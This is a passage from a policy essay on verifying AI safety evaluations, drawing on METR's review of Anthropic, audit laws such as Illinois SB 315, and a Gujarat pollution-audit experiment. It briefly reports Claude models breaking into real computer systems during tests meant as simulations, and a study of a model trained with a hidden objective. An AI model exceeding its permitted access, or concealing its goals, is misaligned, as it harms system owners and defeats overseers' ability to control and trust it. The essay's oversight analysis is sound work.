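Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the two estimates can both be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and the other half is waiting for training runs, the whole project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier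 claim of a fourfold gain on similar grounds. On one straightforward reading, that claim means AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's reviewer considered this very unlikely.

According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August report said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than double. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was technically accurate, but it made the speed-up sound clearly below double when the estimate was borderline.

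METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second document published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, but securities law may also have encouraged it, since investors can sue over a misleading statement in such a filing.

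### What the public could not see

Readers of METR's assessment could check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

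Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most insurers had. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the risk METR was trying to measure, whereas releasing Pennsylvania drivers' mileage would not have made driving more dangerous. But a faster method is also valuable to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a particular redaction protects the public, Anthropic or both.

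METR's earlier work with the industry involved less secrecy, at least about the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of them had withheld information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Research methods are probably more sensitive than accounts of how a company supervises its agents, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive.

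Preparing for outside scrutiny can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, employees gathering material for METR found another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

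Anthropic has since offered more access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. The company reports that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, a figure Calvin included in his list. That number depends on how Anthropic divides its research into tasks and what it counts as leading one, and evaluators with the planned access could check both.

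## Design choices that keep a safety metric open to challenge

Anthropic's plan to let evaluators work inside the company would help outsiders check its figures, but Anthropic could cancel the plan at any time. Legislatures can make scrutiny more durable by deciding what a passing result proves in court, who writes the test, who sees the data, who hires the auditor and how the test changes.

### What a passing result proves

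A law can separate the duty from the metric. For example, it might require developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from helping with cyberattacks, and name a hacking test as one piece of evidence that they did. A developer that passes can show the result to a judge, but a victim can still argue that the test missed the danger. Washington's title insurance law instead merges the two, so a rate that soundly estimates cost meets the duty.

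American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence, but not proof, of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, decided in 1932, a company lost two coal barges in a storm. Its tugs had no working radios, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the company liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

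Some recent proposals would give test results more legal weight through independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state approves to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers an "affirmative defense" against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BillTrack50 describes the effect as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. An Ohio draft included a similar presumption, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing.

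A rebuttable presumption is milder than SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill that would have protected developers who followed their own protocols. The victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so how much the presumption changes in practice depends on who has the evidence. Suppose a certified model helps an attacker shut down a hospital. To rebut the presumption, patients might need to show that testers gave the model one attempt at each task when a criminal could easily make ten. That information is in the developer's files, which the patients can demand only if the judge lets the case reach discovery.

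Even when a rule treats compliance as ordinary evidence, compliance can become a defence if judges stop asking whether the test works, as many did with employers' grievance procedures. A statute could require courts to give a test result weight only after the developer has shown that the test measures the harm in dispute.

All this leaves companies less certain of their legal position. The best objection is that they will volunteer for fewer tests if passing earns them little. Supporters of SB 813 relied on this incentive, since companies would choose to be certified in return for some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The objection is strong against voluntary schemes, but Illinois has avoided it with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory and leaves victims' existing rights intact. A state that prefers a voluntary scheme could offer a smaller reward, such as protection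 from punitive damages, so that victims could still recover their losses.

### Who writes the standard and who can replace it

Companies can spare staff to write technical standards, and governments can pay for other experts to take part. The EU subsidises a few organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in European standards work, including the consumer body ANEC. An expert who works for consumers has a reason to look for harms that a draft leaves out. The money pays for attendance and drafting time, but national standards bodies hold the votes. Whoever awards the grants also influences which critics take part.

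Disclosing drafters' employers is much easier. It would have shown legislators that the task force behind the 2005 actuarial standard included a leading opponent of unisex rates, but not who wrote which sentence. A standards body should therefore also publish its drafts and the comments it receives, with its reasons for rejecting any comments. People may speak less frankly in public, but publishing the reasons for a decision without a transcript of the discussion would avoid much of that problem.

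Technical bodies don't always accept that they are making public policy. Insurance Journal reported that, after the Casualty Actuarial Society restored its ratemaking principles in 2021, a regulatory actuary said the dispute was not a public policy issue and noted that the society's constitution barred members from giving opinions on its behalf about matters of public interest. Yet Washington had already written one of those principles into a statute.

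A government needs some way to replace a private standard that is weak or late. Article 41 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" for high-risk AI when standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that fall short of the request or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, though a company can use its own solution if it shows that the solution is at least as good.

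The Commission can use this power only if it has not published a reference to a suitable standard in the Official Journal and does not expect to do so soon, so the power is mainly a remedy for missing standards. For a weak standard already in use, a separate EU regulation on standardisation lets a member state or the European Parliament object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference, which removes some or all of the presumption. Consumer groups and individual companies cannot start this procedure themselves, so they must persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

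Officials might write a worse standard than the experts they replace, and companies that had prepared for the old one would have to start again. A government also needs its own specialists before anyone will believe its threat to take over. But it may not have to carry out the threat, as the actuaries' reversal in 2021 showed.

### Access to the data behind a result

Critics cannot propose a better metric if only the company has the data to test it, as women's groups found in Pennsylvania. A regulator can order companies to collect the missing data and let approved researchers analyse it.

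Mortgage lending shows how this can work. American lenders have had to report the race, sex and income of applicants since 1990. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then asked local lenders for dozens of further details, such as applicants' credit histories. They found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Critics were able to reanalyse the figures themselves, which let them challenge the study's data and methods in detail.

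Researchers need a record of every attempt at an AI test as well as the final score. If a company's score includes only the hacking exercises its model solved on the first try, researchers could use the full record to work out how many it solved within ten attempts and how many it solved every time.

The best objection to disclosure is that detailed records could help criminals or rival developers, as Anthropic argued when it removed evidence from METR's assessment. Regulators can reduce this risk by letting researchers work in a secure facility and checking their findings before publication. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar arrangement for the largest online platforms. A national regulator approves the researchers and requests the data for them, and the platform can ask for changes if disclosure would reveal trade secrets or create a security problem.

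Illinois gives auditors more access than it gives regulators. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The law does not require the developer to provide an unredacted copy, but it exempts any that the state holds from public records requests.

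### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Audits can also fail because companies hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required many high-polluting factories there to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator.

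Factories chose their auditors and negotiated the fee. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could also lose their certification for false reports.

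The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, a lottery assigned each plant an auditor, who was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

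The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system and found that false reports were common. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

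The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement probably did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants account for part of the average reduction. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

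The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties help explain why the rise was so small. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

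The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the extra money without doing extra work. A related trial, described in the companion report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Preliminary results showed more citations and closure warnings, but no significant rise in costly penalties or fall in pollution.

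Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the results might weaken after two years, for instance if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. The regulator was persuaded. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator extended random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither officials nor factories a choice of auditor.

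### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over to AI, since an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has the same reason to be lenient. The remedy is harder to copy, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can test frontier models and only a few companies build them. A lottery among three evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient, but each evaluator would meet the same developers again and might want other work from them. Banning evaluators from consulting for the companies they audit would help, but it would shrink an already small pool.

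Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of time. They say reputation may matter more when there are few auditors, but that American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

Back-checks need more adjustment to work for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe with the same equipment about ten days later. An AI model's score depends on the tools, instructions and time that testers give it, so two honest teams can get different results. If one team gets a model to solve 60 hacking exercises and another gets it to solve only 40, the second team may be less skilled, and a bonus for agreement could penalise the better team. For dangerous abilities, regulators should reward testers for successes that another team can reproduce, even if that team had not found them on its own.

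The back-checks would also have to cover part of every audit. If a developer has one audit a year and the regulator repeats a random 20% of audits, it will check that developer only once every five years on average. Instead, a second team could repeat 10 of the 50 tests in each audit, chosen at random. If the first team had falsified five results, the second team would have a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them.

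Regulators could also test evaluators by planting a problem and checking whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat, planting a violation would have meant asking factories to pollute more, but planting a flaw in software is easier. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only send it questions failed. A regulator could use similar exercises to certify evaluators and to learn how much access they need. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing would not prove that an evaluator could find every flaw.

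### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SB 315 made Illinois the first American state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier AI safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

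These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois General Assembly did not provide for back-checks, but it required auditors to describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, so a suspicious reader would have more information to examine than a certificate alone.

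The auditor also reports only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own frontier safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully applied a threshold set far too high. In Gujarat, by contrast, the government set the pollution limits.

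California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state will set up a process for approving verification organisations to assess whether AI safeguards work as intended, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told Axios in 2025 that the new version would change the type of legal protection it offered. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers would check products against safety standards set by the state. This would address the problem of companies setting their own thresholds, if the state's standards are specific enough. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether to license such organisations.

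Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Fathom (2026) praised its plan for a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Competition may encourage verifiers to develop better tests, but in Gujarat auditors also competed on price and leniency. This market is safer if verifiers compete for the regulator's approval and cannot win customers by being lenient.

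Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do not depend on developers for fees, because taxpayers fund them. Government staff at the two institutes test models, and in 2024, under their earlier names, the institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. However, they depended on voluntary agreements for early access, so a company could refuse or allow very little time. A government may also be lenient with domestic companies that it wants to beat foreign rivals, and a new administration can change an institute's priorities.

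| Scheme | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | What does the tester check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory, at a negotiated price | State pollution limits |
| Gujarat, experiment | Lottery | Central fund, at a fixed price | State pollution limits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | The law and the developer's framework |
| California SB 813 | Probably the developer, from a state-approved list | Probably the developer | Whether safeguards work as intended |
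| UK and US institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Mainly dangerous abilities and safeguards |

Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model without a large change to its law. SB 315 already makes large developers share the state's cost of running the scheme. Legislators could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors by lottery. The best objection is that the state might assign a developer an auditor who is incompetent or cannot keep secrets. To address this, the law could let a developer reject an auditor for a stated reason, if the state finds the reason good enough.

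### Reviews, incidents and multiple measures

A metric that nobody has to revisit can last long after people know it is misleading, as the cigarette tar test did. A fixed review date requires someone to reconsider it. Illinois developers will have to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The public will therefore often learn the reason for a change only after it takes effect, and the state has no power to reject the change.

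Advance notice would be better. A company that wants to loosen a threshold could publish its proposal 90 days before the change, with its current models' results under the old and new limits. If the old limit would restrict a model due for release next month and the new one would not, readers could take that into account. The company might still have a good scientific reason for the change.

Frequent reviews give the industry more opportunities to weaken the rule. Opponents of Montana's unisex insurance law challenged it in almost every legislative session until they won. Making it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen one would help, but it could lock in a test that has become needlessly strict. A regulator could deal with that by requiring evidence for changes in either direction and a longer delay only for loosening.

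Incident reports can show whether a metric works outside the laboratory, much as real crashes led American car insurers' testing institute to add a new crash test. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers and regulators would now know much more about which security measures work. Incident reports are also biased, because companies with good monitoring find more incidents. A regulator that punished every report would encourage companies to look less carefully.

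The definition of a reportable incident also affects how well a safety test can be checked. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model can count without an injury if it substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's four disclosed cases of models breaking into real systems during tests would probably not qualify unless somebody had been hurt. Such near misses are useful for checking a test because they happen before a catastrophe. A regulator could collect reports of them confidentially without treating each one as a violation.

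Using several measures makes it harder to satisfy a rule while causing the harm it targets in another way. Laws that required equal life insurance prices for Black customers, for example, did not measure whether insurers had stopped selling to them. In AI testing, suppose three measures each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them can trigger safeguards, all three will miss the model only 2.7% of the time. But if each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, together they will flag about 14%, and a false alarm can delay a useful product. In practice, tests often share blind spots, so the gain in safety would probably be smaller.

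### A sample clause for a hacking threshold

The following clause applies these choices to a single threshold. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need evidence to set them.

1. **Duty.** A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from materially helping anyone to carry out a serious cyberattack.
2. **Threshold.** Before releasing a model, a developer must apply the safeguards listed by the agency if the model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking exercises within ten attempts each, or if novices who use it complete at least twice as many practical hacking tasks as novices who do not. The agency may also require the safeguards if an incident shows comparable ability.
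3. **Testing.** The agency chooses a qualified tester by lottery and pays a fixed fee from a charge on developers. A second tester repeats a random fifth of the exercises. Any success that the agency can reproduce counts towards the total.
4. **Records.** The developer and testers must keep a record of every attempt for five years and give the agency unredacted copies. Approved researchers may use the records in a secure facility to test other measures. The agency may remove dangerous details before they publish.
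5. **Legal effect.** A result below the threshold is evidence of reasonable care, but only against the risks the test measures. It does not prevent the agency or a court from finding that the developer broke the duty in paragraph 1.
6. **Revision.** The agency must review the threshold every year and within 90 days of a serious incident. It must publish the reasons for any change, the drafters' employers and the results of current models under the old and new versions. A looser threshold takes effect no sooner than 90 days after publication.

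Suppose a model solves only 45 exercises within ten attempts, and novices who use it complete 30% more tasks than those without it. Under this clause, the developer can release it without the listed safeguards. Six months later, criminals combine the model with a new software tool and shut down a hospital. If the hospital sues, the developer can show the court its test results, and the hospital can argue that the developer knew about the tool and should have tested the model with it. Meanwhile, the agency repeats the exercises with the tool and finds that the model now solves 70, so it requires the safeguards and adds the tool to future tests.

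The developer may object that it passed the test and should not have to defend its decision in court. It could still win if the new tool was hard to foresee, because its duty is only to take reasonable care. The agency would also have to keep some exercises secret and replace them regularly, since developers might train their models on them. The trial with novices might take weeks, so the agency would need enough testers to avoid delaying every release.
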